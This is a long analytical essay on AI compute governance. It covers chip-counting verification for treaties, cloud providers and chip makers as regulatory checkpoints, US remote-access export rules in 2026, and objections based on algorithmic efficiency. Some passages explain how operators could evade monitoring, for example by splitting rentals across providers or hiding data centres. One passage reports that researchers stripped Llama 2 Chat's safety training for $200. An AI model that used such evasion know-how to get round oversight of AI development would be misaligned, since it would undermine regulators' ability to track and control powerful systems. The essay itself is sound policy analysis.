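Chips bought before an agreement would be the hardest to account for, because nobody has a complete list of who owns them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips fall out of use in frontier AI development within about four years. Plutonium, by contrast, remains usable in weapons for thousands of years. If an agreement registered every new chip, a hidden stock would gradually matter less at the frontier, although more efficient training methods would keep it useful for longer.

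### Detecting a forbidden training run

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit set out the technical scheme Baker referred to. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those parameters. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could assemble a large number of unregistered chips.

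Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,300 of them, or 4.3 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those involved is about

1 − (1 − 0.043)ⁿ

Checking about 70 chips gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the state has a million chips, the same run involves only 0.43 per cent of them, and the inspectors need to check about 700. Either number is practical. The calculation assumes that the records survive and that the owner cannot swap chips before the inspectors arrive. It also assumes that the list includes every chip involved, and the assumption of a complete list failed in Iraq.

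In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart conceded that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argued that greater access can often take their place. For example, a government that cannot trust the data a chip reports could send people into the data centre. On this view, a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of technology.

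In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues preferred to combine six overlapping but largely independent layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. The layers were security features built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale development and deployment this way, but that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. In 2025, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also issued a brief on verifying frontier AI.

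Governments could already use satellite images, purchase records, whistleblowers and visits to declared sites, all long used in arms control. These methods work best for establishing how many chips a state has and where they are. Finding reliable evidence of what the chips have computed still needs research. In the near future, governments could therefore verify a limit on the size of declared data centres with some confidence, but not a rule about what people train in them.

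### Secrets that inspections reveal

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the state being inspected. When no arrangement meets both conditions, states go without an agreement even if both sides would benefit from one.

Sastry and colleagues saw this problem both in counting chips and in monitoring their use. Inspectors who enter a data centre might learn other sensitive information, and current monitoring techniques are probably too intrusive to use between states. Better sensors would not necessarily help, because a device precise enough to recognise a forbidden training run may also reveal something about the permitted ones, including commercial secrets and military projects. Even a simple register of chips would give a rival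 a list of sites to attack in a war.

Baker's answer about locations is reasonable, since states have disclosed sites at least as sensitive. It is less convincing about the contents of the chips. An inspector can count warheads without learning their design, but anyone who copies the parameters of a frontier model has the model. Inspectors would therefore need something like flexHEG's signed statements, and both governments would have to trust the equipment that produced them.

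### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known understanding on military AI between the United States and China, and it does not involve chips. As CNAS had pointed out two years earlier, a rival probably could not observe whether a state was keeping AI out of nuclear command, and counting chips would not reveal it either.

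After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned the next exchange for no later than November. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). These arrangements provide for communication but do not limit training or commit either country to count its chips.

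Countries could run a small joint trial before making any such commitment. Sastry and colleagues pointed to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to show that their methods worked. In 1974, the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it.

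## Cloud companies and chip makers as checkpoints, 2021 to 2022

A treaty on AI chips would need inspectors and the consent of rival states. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for this use. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that these companies could help prevent the misuse of AI, and in 2021 GovAI developed the idea in a list of research questions. American lawmakers and officials later took up parts of it, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy.

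### What cloud companies already did

The 2020 report covers cloud computing in only two paragraphs, beginning with the risk that a provider might cheat its customers. Someone who pays for an AI service over the internet can't see the machine, so the provider could save money by running a weaker model than advertised, or use private data in ways it had promised not to. Remote attestation and similar methods could let customers check.

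Brundage and colleagues then considered customers who might misuse the machines. One provider serves many developers, so a change in its rules affects all of them. Providers already verified customers' identities through know-your-customer checks and had acceptable use policies, contract terms that forbid activities such as attacking other computers. The report proposed extending both to cover the misuse of AI. It also suggested a forum where providers could share good practice in detecting abuse, perhaps within an existing industry body such as the Cloud Security Alliance.

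The report did not explain how a provider would recognise the misuse of AI. Recipients complain when a customer sends spam, but if a customer trains a dangerous model, no outsider has a reason to complain until someone uses it.

### GovAI's questions about compute providers

In the list that Anderljung and Carlier compiled in June 2021, Markus Anderljung wrote an entry on "compute providers", by which he meant both cloud companies and chip makers. He asked which kinds of monitoring and restriction were technically possible at a reasonable cost, and mentioned several options:

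- **Monitoring.** Providers could work out how much computing power each customer had and look for signs of illicit use.
- **Caps.** Providers could limit how much any one customer could use.
- **Help with existing laws.** Virginia had banned deepfake pornography, and Texas and California had restricted deepfakes of politicians. Regulators could insist that providers help to enforce such laws.
- **Export rules.** The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen countries coordinate their export controls, covered some advanced chips but not the renting of them. Governments could adopt an interpretation that covered both.
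- **Disclosure.** Providers could form a consortium and publish how much hardware they supplied to each country.

Caps would be the easiest to introduce, since cloud companies already limit how many machines a new account can start, mainly to prevent fraud and manage capacity. Anderljung was less sure about export rules, partly because he doubted they could restrict particular uses of computing.

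He wanted to start with small, clear cases and expand as regulators learned more. Even a modest duty would make providers build systems for checking customers, which governments could later use for stricter rules. But deepfakes are a poor place to start, because people can make them on a home computer. A provider that screened for them would catch few offenders and learn little about judging a large training run.

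Anderljung also asked whether governments should start with cloud companies or chip makers. A cloud company can see how customers use its machines from day to day and can cut them off immediately. A chip maker usually doesn't know how a chip is used after selling it. But the developers who use the most computing power often own their hardware, so a rule for cloud companies could miss the riskiest developers. There are also fewer chip makers to supervise.

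### Duties that rise with computing power

The most developed proposal in the entry came from Shahar Avin, a lead author of the 2020 report. He had not yet published the proposal, and Anderljung and Carlier give only an outline. The more computing power someone could use, the more rules and checks they would face. Large users would have to report what they were using the computing power for, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator could make spot checks.

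The outline contains no numbers, so the three tiers below are invented examples of how the scheme might work. They assume Nvidia A100 chips, the best available in 2021, running at 30 per cent of their peak speed.

| Chips the user can access | What they could do in 90 days | Duties in this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Up to 7.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's training | The provider checks the user's identity |
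| 101 to 1,000 | Up to 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over twice GPT-3's training | The user also reports its purposes once a year |
| More than 1,000 | More than 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP | The user also reports each large project in advance and accepts spot checks |

Suppose a developer rents 3,000 chips and reports using 1,000 to train a translation model and 2,000 to answer customers' requests. In a spot check, the regulator asks the cloud company for its scheduling records, which show that 2,800 of the chips have been running a single job for the past month. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the resulting model is dangerous, because the false report is itself an offence. This is the best feature of Avin's scheme, since nobody in 2021 had a reliable test for dangerous models.

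Spot checks also have to be frequent enough to deter. If the regulator checks a tenth of large users each quarter, chosen at random, someone who cheats all year has a

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent

chance of facing at least one check. If it checks a quarter of them, the chance rises to 68 per cent. There would be few users in the top tier, so a regulator might be able to check all of them.

A user might try to avoid the top tier by renting 400 chips from each of three providers. This wouldn't reduce the user's duties, which depend on the total, but each provider would see only a medium-sized customer. To discover all 1,200 chips, the regulator would need records from all three providers and would have to know that the accounts belonged to the same user. The scheme therefore depends on good identity checks, even for fairly small customers.

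British researchers, including Avin, later proposed similar tiers for publicly funded computing. His 2021 scheme was more ambitious because it would also have applied to companies that paid for their own computing.

### Parler's month offline

Anderljung tested the idea against a recent case. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business stopped serving Parler, a social network where people had organised the storming of the US Capitol. Amazon said Parler had broken its terms of service, and other companies also dropped the network. Parler returned about a month later, hosted by SkySilk. Anderljung and Carlier suggest that it could have returned much sooner with more money and technical expertise, for example by setting up its own servers.

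Anderljung took the case as a sign that customers would move to escape regulation and that governments would therefore have to coordinate worldwide. The case is weaker evidence than he thought. The entry describes SkySilk as a Russian company, but it was Californian, and Parler was not escaping a law. Amazon had enforced its own contract, so any other American host was free to accept Parler, whereas a legal duty would have applied to SkySilk too.

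Parler also needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A developer that needed thousands of connected accelerators in 2021 would have had far fewer alternatives. Losing a provider would have delayed a large project, perhaps by months, but would not necessarily have ended it, because developers save copies of a model during training and could continue from the latest copy elsewhere.

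The case shows a problem with relying on providers' own policies. Anderljung asked whether Amazon had acted because it feared a public backlash. If so, its decision is a poor guide to how it would treat a dangerous AI project the public had never heard of.

### Lessons from DNA orders and bank accounts

In an entry on the GovAI list, Toby Shevlane drew a comparison with companies that make DNA to order. He noted that some of them screen requests, and that others had proposed building locks into the machines. He asked how hard it is to screen DNA orders compared with the code a customer sends to a cloud company to train a model.

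Training code is probably much harder to screen than DNA orders. A DNA order contains the sequence the customer wants, so the company can compare it with known pathogens. But the code for training a harmless language model can be almost identical to the code for a dangerous one. The difference may be the data, the amount of training or how the customer later uses the model, and a cloud provider may see none of these clearly.

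Banking, which Anderljung mentioned, is a closer parallel. A bank has to verify its customers' identities, and in the United States it has to report cash transactions above $10,000, even if they seem legitimate. Some criminals split their money into smaller deposits, so banks also have to look for that pattern. Cloud companies could likewise check identities and report large users without judging their code. Checks by banks work as well as they do partly because the law applies to every bank in a country, though money laundering remains common.

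### Objections from customers, providers and regulators

Monitoring could expose customers' secrets, as Anderljung acknowledged. A provider can reduce this risk by using only the information it needs for billing, such as the number of chips and the hours of use. That would be enough to place a customer in one of Avin's tiers, but not to check what the customer says it is doing. Confidential computing, which hides the work from the provider, makes such a check even harder. The 2020 report recommended both better enclaves and better checks by cloud companies, but did not discuss the conflict between them. Attestation might resolve the conflict, but in 2021 it was not practical for a large training run.

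Providers might also resent the new duties and resist later ones, and heavy rules could slow AI development in the countries that adopt them. Anderljung advised beginning with clear cases partly for these reasons. Small initial duties could also gradually change what people expect of a provider. He also saw that strict terms at the large companies could create a market for less careful providers that governments would find harder to influence.

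The objection about developers who own their hardware is more serious. Google trains models in its own data centres, so a rule for cloud companies would make it responsible for checking itself. Other developers rent from a company with a stake in their success. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the machines that trained GPT-3. A provider in that position has little reason to report its partner. Spot checks by a regulator would help in both cases, as would records from chip makers, which could show who owned large numbers of accelerators.

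Anderljung accepted that providers could do little if people learned to cause great harm with small amounts of computing power or to spread the work across many untraceable machines. The same would be true if most of the harm came from governments that owned all the computing power they needed.

### Competition law

In *Compute and Antitrust*, published on Verfassungsblog in August 2022, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, another lead author of the 2020 report, argued that competition authorities had spent years on data and online advertising but had neglected computing power. Amazon had 32 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 21 per cent and Google 8 per cent, or 61 per cent together. A company needed land, electricity, cooling and expert staff to have its own data centre, so few could avoid renting.

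Belfield and Hua also thought computing power would be easier to regulate than a company's other sources of strength. An authority can measure computing power, and can order a company to sell a data centre or let competitors use it. But engineers whom the authority transfers to a competitor can resign, and ordering a company to share its data may conflict with privacy law.

Their GPU market figures are misleading on this point. They put Intel at 62 per cent and Nvidia at only 20 per cent because they include the graphics circuits in ordinary PCs. Nvidia was far ahead in AI accelerators.

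They discussed four areas of competition law:

- **Mergers.** Authorities can block a purchase that would give one company too much control over the supply chain. Nvidia had abandoned its attempt to buy Arm in February 2022 after several of them objected.
- **Abuse of dominance.** The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Amazon's cloud business. Belfield and Hua expected it to examine whether Amazon rewarded customers for buying only from it or favoured its own products.
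- **Collusion.** Companies may want to agree on security features for AI chips, as the 2020 report had recommended. A badly designed agreement could exclude new competitors.
- **State aid.** The proposed European Chips Act would let governments subsidise chip factories, provided that the aid was necessary, appropriate and proportionate.

Collusion is also a concern for the forum for cloud companies. Providers can probably share methods for detecting abuse, but an agreement among the three largest to refuse a particular customer could look like an illegal boycott. A law that required each of them to refuse would avoid this problem.

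Competition policy can also conflict with the use of companies as checkpoints. Three large cloud companies are easier to supervise than thirty small ones, so a regulator that relies on them has a reason to tolerate their dominance. Belfield and Hua did not settle which aim should come first. Authorities have since paid the subject more attention. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) covers mergers in the industry and an American review of partnerships between companies.

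### Customer checks in American law

The American government had already begun planning customer checks for cloud computing, for a reason unrelated to AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and leaving before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. The department would also be able to restrict accounts held by particular people or in particular countries.

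President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the plan so that providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, this covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a very powerful cluster.

In January 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring each provider to have a written procedure for identifying customers and to collect their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Foreign resellers of its services would have to do the same. The rule was close to the monitoring in GovAI's list, but it covered only foreign customers. The department had not finalized it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order, including its instruction to require reports on AI training, but left his own 2021 order in place.

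### Renting restricted chips abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as American controls on China tightened. In one case, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the deal was worth about $100 million, and an Indonesian company bought the chips only after finding INF Tech as a customer.

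BIS was cautious at first. In May 2025 it warned chip suppliers to watch for cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers, which it treated as a sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Members of Congress wanted to give BIS clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let it require licences for remote use of controlled technology when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argued that it defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. By mid-November the Senate had still not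 passed the bill.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS then acted without the new law. Its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined performance score of 12 million, which for Nvidia's H100 comes to

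12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 30 per cent of their peak speed, these could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, nearly six times the compute used to train GPT-3 but less than a fifth of the EU threshold. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would be about three times the limit even if they were no faster than H100s.

The rule makes chip suppliers check the customers of the data centres they sell to. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier has to obtain records of the data centre's own checks, including who owns the companies that rent from it. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before selling. A data centre that starts serving such customers above the limit after the sale also needs a licence. Those that already did so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain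 one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

Anderljung had asked whether to start with cloud companies or chip makers, and this rule uses chip makers to reach cloud companies. American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but they can stop it from receiving chips. This addresses the worry about customers moving abroad well, as long as foreign data centres cannot buy equally good chips elsewhere.

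Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS also claims that its October 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, such as a Chinese company remotely using more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had understood the 2023 rule differently.

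Nvidia has adopted a similar dividing line. It told customers it would not sell chips to companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report based on unnamed sources and relayed by ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A chip maker enforcing a limit on how its customers use their machines was one of the possibilities Anderljung raised in 2021.

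Avin wanted duties to depend on how much computing power someone had, whoever they were, but the duties in the 2026 American rule depend on where the customer or its parent company is based. A British company could therefore rent ten times the limit from the same data centre without reporting what the computing power was for.

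## How compute governance got its name, and the objections it met

Secure chips, university computing, export controls and checks by cloud companies began as separate proposals. In 2021 researchers began writing about them as one subject, called "compute governance", and making a general argument for it that critics could test.

### The term in dated texts

Earlier writers discussed the idea without using the name. Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang's 2018 paper as one of the first to show why computing power mattered for governing AI, but Hwang described hardware as a "point of control". The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a topic page called *Compute governance*. The oldest post listed there, from January 2021, is about what it means to become an expert in "AI hardware".

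The term appears in GovAI's list of 3 June 2021, where Anderljung and Carlier grouped four entries under the heading "Compute Governance ideas". Anderljung did not define it, but referred interested readers to Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Saif Khan, and cited then-unpublished work by Brundage and Avin. These researchers had probably been using the term among themselves for some time, so the heading may not be its first use.

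That autumn Lennart Heim, who had trained as an electrical engineer, published *Transformative AI and Compute* in four parts on the same forum. He had spent about 300 hours on it during a Stanford fellowship, with a mentor from CSET. Part three, dated 14 October 2021, introduced compute governance as "a subfield of AI governance". Heim took most of the reasoning from GovAI's list and added that people in AI governance disagreed about most intermediate goals but tended to agree that less cautious developers should have less access to compute. He based this on early research and conversations, presumably with people who already took the risks of AI seriously.

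In a footnote, Heim guessed that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly "within the next decades" and might legally classify it as a weapon. The first prediction came true within a year, when the United States announced export controls on AI chips in October 2022. Those rules treat the chips as civilian goods with military uses, not as weapons.

In March 2022 Jan Hendrik Kirchner published a post titled *Compute governance: the role of commodity hardware*. By July the EA Forum page defined compute governance as the subfield concerned with "controlling and governing access to computational resources", and credited the definition to him. The name was in use before the American chip controls made the subject widely known.

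### The argument in four premises

The case that Anderljung and Heim made in 2021 has four premises:

1. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute.
2. Compute is physical. It takes up space and uses energy, so outsiders can detect it.
3. A few companies supply the most advanced chips.
4. The other inputs (data, algorithms and talent) are harder to control because people can copy them or take them elsewhere.

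A government that wants to observe or influence the most capable AI should therefore look first at compute. The argument does not show that governments should intervene, or that controlling compute would be enough.

On the first premise, Anderljung wrote that powerful systems would probably need massive amounts of compute, especially if the "scaling hypothesis" proved correct. The hypothesis is that developers can keep making AI more capable mainly by training larger networks with more compute.

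In a later interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim separated the premises by how long they might last. An owner can exclude others from a chip, and anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed. He called these two properties "fundamental features" of compute. The concentrated supply chain was only a "state of affairs" that could change, though he did not expect it to soon. The distinction matters because American policy has relied heavily on the less permanent advantage, the supply chain.

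The argument also depends on a reason to regulate how companies develop AI, since governments regulate most products when someone sells or uses them. Sastry and colleagues gave two reasons. First, a finished model can run on relatively few chips, so regulators could not reliably find every copy, especially after a theft or public release. Second, some harm spreads far beyond where someone uses the model. For example, a person who uses one to design a pathogen can send the design anywhere. Both reasons apply mainly to severe harms and do not justify controlling the training of a model whose worst faults a court could remedy afterwards.

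### From three uses to a framework

Heim first emphasised restriction, but by 2023 he was describing three uses of compute. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (April 2023) has chapters on monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. His reading list, which a user posted to the EA Forum that September, also divides the subject into monitoring, restricting and promoting access.

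Heim was a lead author on the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which sorts policies by three "capacities" that compute could give a government. These capacities closely match his three uses, though not one to one.

| Heim's use | Capacity in the 2024 paper | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Visibility: knowing who develops and uses advanced AI | Reports of large training runs, an international chip register, monitoring of workloads that protects privacy |
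| Promote, and partly restrict | Allocation: influencing who can build which systems, and when | Computing for beneficial projects, wider access across countries, a joint international AI project |
| Restrict | Enforcement: responding to broken rules or preventing violations | Limits on connecting chips, remote shut-off, approval by several parties before a training run |

Heim's list probably influenced this framework, but Sastry and colleagues gave other origins for it. They wrote that they reached the categories by trial and error, and that they also drew on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources and on the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

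The paper also turned the 2021 premises into a comparison of inputs, with each property rated high, medium or low.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

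These ratings are judgements. Compute scores highest on every property, but the last column shows where controlling compute stops being useful. Few companies can produce a frontier model, yet once one exists, copies of it are hard to find.

Some of the proposed mechanisms went well beyond GovAI's list. Under "multiparty control", a large group of chips would start a training run only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard, the permissive action link, which requires more than one authorised person to unlock the weapon. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme situations. They disagreed among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable.

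Heim was cautious about building enforcement into chips. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he discussed Nvidia's attempt to stop people from mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum on its gaming cards. Ethereum mining reads memory in a distinctive pattern, so Nvidia programmed the cards to slow down when they detected it. The restriction worked until Nvidia accidentally released software that disabled it. Thieves stole some of the company's source code in 2022, and users eventually got around the restriction. A restriction on AI training would be harder to design, because training has no single pattern and developers could alter their programs to avoid detection. Heim preferred mechanisms that let an honest owner prove what a chip had done.

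### Ordinary chips as a way around control

Kirchner writes about commodity hardware, which bears on the second and third premises. If developers could train a frontier model on chips anyone can buy in a shop, governments would have to monitor far more than a few suppliers and large data centres.

At present, regulators can ignore most chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated that the high-end AI chips made for data centres in 2022 were less than 1 per cent of all advanced chips, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They also cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

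A gaming card does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre GPU, however. Suppose one has a tenth of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, at 30 per cent of peak speed, would then need

10²⁵ / (9.9 × 10¹³ × 0.30 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 43,000 cards

A large company or a government could buy that many. But the calculation assumes the cards would work together as efficiently as H100s, and they wouldn't, because they have less memory and slower connections. If they achieved only 3 per cent of their peak speed, the developer would need 430,000 of them. Somebody would probably notice an order that large, or the electricity the cards used.

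Small differences in connection speed matter much less. Heim estimated in 2023 that the slower connections in the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China made training only 10 to 30 per cent less efficient, a loss that a determined developer would accept.

Spreading the work over many sites would be harder to detect than one warehouse full of gaming cards. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered training across huge numbers of scattered machines technically infeasible. Later that year, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual formula this took

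6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

which is about a fifth of GPT-3's training. The machines contained data-centre chips, so a register of those chips could still have included them. The project is better evidence that a developer could divide a run among several small data centres than that it could use home computers.

Detection has other limits. Sastry and colleagues noted that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. And most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose machines, so a satellite image doesn't show whether anyone inside is training AI. The second premise is therefore much more reliable for counting registered chips than for finding secret training runs.

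### Whether anyone could keep paying for more

In January 2022 two CSET researchers, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, questioned the first premise on different grounds. In a paper named after OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*, they asked how much longer computing power could drive progress. They argued that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months because developers would run into rising costs, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. Progress would then have to depend more on better algorithms.

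They were right about that rate. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released 34 months later, took 2 × 10²⁵. That is a 64-fold increase, or one doubling every 5.7 months. At the older rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled ten times and reached 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The difference in cost is enormous. Sastry and colleagues assumed that an H100 rented for about $5.60 an hour and ran at 30 per cent of its peak speed. On those assumptions, a run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $105 million. They also wrote that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost "no less than $100 million", which is true but far too low, since the same assumptions give

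10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 3,600) × $5.60 ≈ $520 million

Suppose that the largest run cost $100 million in March 2023 and that computing power per dollar doubled every 27 months. Three years later, the largest run would cost:

- about $60 billion if compute doubled every 3.4 months
- about $2.5 billion if it doubled every six months.

Few companies could justify spending the first amount on a single model, but several could pay the second. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. Developers also built much larger clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, while one frontier developer was using 100,000 chips by 2025, according to O'Gara and colleagues. If those were H100s, their combined peak speed would be about 80 times that of the GPT-3 cluster.

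Lohn and Musser therefore correctly predicted that the fastest trend would end, but slower growth has been enough to support the first premise. The high cost even helps governments by keeping the number of developers small. If investors stopped paying for larger training runs, others would have time to catch up with the frontier, and a rule based on exceptionally large amounts of compute would single out fewer companies.

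### When the same capability needs less compute

As algorithms improve, smaller organisations can gradually achieve capabilities that once required a large data centre. This weakens control over compute, even while developers keep spending more.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. The 44-fold improvement that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition between 2012 and 2019 is about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues placed the results of many different tests on a single scale. They found faster progress than earlier studies had, but their results were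 broadly consistent with those studies.

The choice of rate makes a large difference within a few years. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after two years it is

10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and if it falls sixfold a year, it is

10²⁵ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The second figure is slightly less than GPT-3 took. At 30 per cent utilisation, the number of H100s needed to finish in 90 days would fall as follows.

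| Years from now | Threefold a year: FLOP | H100s | Sixfold a year: FLOP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 720 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 480 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 53 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 3 |

The four-year figures are much less reliable than the others, because a small error in the rate grows each year. Researchers also have to infer efficiency from models whose developers often do not disclose their training compute. A higher test score may come from better data or from practice on similar questions. Distilled models are cheap partly because someone else paid for an expensive run. Some new methods may save a large fraction of the compute only in large runs, in which case smaller developers would benefit less than the average suggests.

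Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Heim for 80,000 Hours, put the objection most starkly. He thought people might be able to train really dangerous models on home computers in about ten years. One gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed can perform about 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year at 30 per cent utilisation. The compute needed for the example above would fall to that level in about eight and a half years at the threefold rate, or about five at the sixfold rate. Faster cards would shorten both times, and limited memory could lengthen them. The rate might also slow long before then, but Wiblin's guess of ten years was plausible.

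### Small models and cheap changes

Small organisations can already build some potentially dangerous systems. DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a program of similar size with a different purpose could help someone design a weapon. President Biden's 2023 order took account of this risk by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. A lower threshold helps only if regulators know in advance which kinds of data are dangerous.

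Developers of open models also cannot prevent others from changing them. Sastry and colleagues described how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The altered model answered most requests for harmful information. Meta had used a large amount of compute to train the original, but no plausible limit on compute would have stopped the alteration. Sastry and colleagues conceded that governments would need other policies for such cases.

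### DeepSeek and reasoning models

The efficiency objection reached a much wider public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek had built R1 on its V3 model, and estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

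The price covered only the rental value of the chips for that run, not the research and experiments that came before it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell threefold a year, it would fall about sevenfold in 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek's progress was probably somewhat faster than that, but still within the range researchers had estimated. The release was impressive engineering and good evidence that capabilities spread. It did not show that compute had stopped mattering, since a company with more chips could use the same methods, many of which DeepSeek had published.

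Reasoning models raise a different difficulty, because they improve by using more compute after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, posted to the EA Forum in February 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the consequences depend on where developers use the extra compute. Thresholds based on training compute could stop working if developers use it mainly to answer customers, while the effects are harder to predict if they use it inside the company to train the next model.

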